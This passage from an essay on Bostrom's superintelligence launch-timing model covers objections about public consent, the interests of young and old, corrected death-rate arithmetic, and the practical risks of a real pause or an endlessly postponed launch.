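Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, he expects most would react with disbelief instead of giving a number. He considers it paternalistic to argue that people are confused and would accept on reflection, and he isn't willing to extend paternalism to a gamble with everyone's life. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

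Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that a surgeon's patient also makes the final decision, and still benefits from an analysis of the risks. The consequences of each choice are the same whoever ought to make it. He also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither the most moral nor the most legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to ask how people could nudge them. This is a sound defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't help someone who has read the calculation and wants to refuse.

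A majority vote would also have to settle a conflict of interest between old and young people. Suppose again that the launch risk falls by 10% a year. An old person with a 10% chance of dying each year gains from launching once the risk is down to about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, and so loses almost nothing by waiting another year. They could each make their own decision about surgery, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone.

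### How much a pause would cost

Bostrom's model also overstates how quickly people die. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 remaining years. But under 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Most people who will die within the next 40 years will die towards the end of that time, so far fewer people would die in the first years of a delay than in the model.

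Correcting the formula to use the actual death rate lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 6%, if the risk falls by 10% a year. From a starting risk of 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the people now alive will die faster as they age. The 11-year wait that looked like a sacrifice for future generations would then be close to the best choice for existing people. Waiting would still be pointless if safety hardly improved in the meantime.

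Delay would do even less harm if medicine could extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that good anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer delay, but a commenter complained that he models safety progress in great detail and never estimates how likely such treatments are. Others suggested cryonics. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, and he considers the main obstacle social, since hardly anyone signs up.

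His strongest reply is that a real pause would be much clumsier than a pause in a model. One that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, ending the pause could cause a sudden and more dangerous leap. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require powers that remain after they are no longer needed, and a temporary pause might become permanent. A commenter objected that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would stop work on algorithms as well. That is true, but people choosing a policy have to account for the chance that it fails. They should compare the likely results of a real pause with those of a real race, which could also go wrong.

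Another commenter worried that the launch would never come, because if the model recommends a three-year wait, running it again a year later might produce the same recommendation. It won't if safety has improved, because the threshold stays fixed while the risk falls towards it. But when the launch date arrives, the people using the model may put it off until the next day, and then do the same again. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A new generation of officials, healthy enough to wait, could also have its own reasons for delay. Competition would probably prevent this among several developers, but a single world authority might postpone the launch forever. Its founders could reduce that danger by writing down in advance what level of risk would permit a launch and who would measure it. The same rule would bind them if they were tempted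 to launch too soon.
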